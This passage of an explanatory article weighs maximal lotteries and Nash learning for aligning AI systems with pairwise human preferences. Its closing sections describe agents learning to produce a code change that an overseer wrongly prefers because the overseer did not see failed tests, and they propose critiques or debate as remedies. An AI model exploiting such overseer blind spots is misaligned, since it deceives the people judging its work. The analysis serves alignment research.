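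However, a mixture may not represent minorities fairly. Suppose 40% of overseers rank the reports A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A and 30% rank them C, A, B. The majorities are the same as in the cycle, so the lottery chooses B 20% of the time and C 40%, even though each is the first choice of 30% of overseers. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, even for the people who rank it last.

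### Is a random choice arbitrary?

A maximal lottery could give different recommendations to two clients who ask the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable when consistency matters. The lottery's guarantee also applies only before the draw. Afterward, an overseer who receives B would still prefer A 70% of the time.

Defenders can reply that always choosing one report is arbitrary too, because whichever report the system chooses, the overseer prefers another one more than half the time. Language models already draw their outputs at random, and developers can make the system keep its first choice for each client. For a shared decision, such as which code change to merge, the leader's rule of minimizing the worst defeat avoids choosing at random.

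### Strength of preference and hidden flaws

Pairwise win rates do not measure how much people care. In the college chatbot example, a maximal lottery always leaves out the Pell Grant information because most users would rather not see it.

Part of the reply is that the problem lies in the data. Without information about how strong preferences are, Nash learning already has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility. Developers who collect data on how much people prefer one output to another can use those amounts as φ. For the chatbot, φ(show, leave out) would be the average gain from showing the information, which is positive, so the system would show it. But these amounts come from ordinary utility functions, which developers could average into a score. They need a pairwise function only if the amounts are inconsistent, like the $1, $1 and $4 in the cycle.

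Pairwise methods also reproduce errors caused by what the overseer failed to see. An overseer who doesn't know about the failed tests prefers Change 1 to Change 2 in 95% of comparisons, although Change 2 is better. With only these two options, both agents would learn to produce Change 1 every time. The game rewards an agent for finding outputs that the preference model wrongly favours. A preference model also returns 50% both for equally good outputs and for outputs the overseer can't rank.

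Developers can still improve the comparisons without a score. They can run the tests first, or give the overseer critiques of both changes. They could also let the two agents argue about their proposals before the overseer chooses, which would turn Christiano's game into a debate. The agent proposing Change 2 would then have a reason to mention the failed tests.
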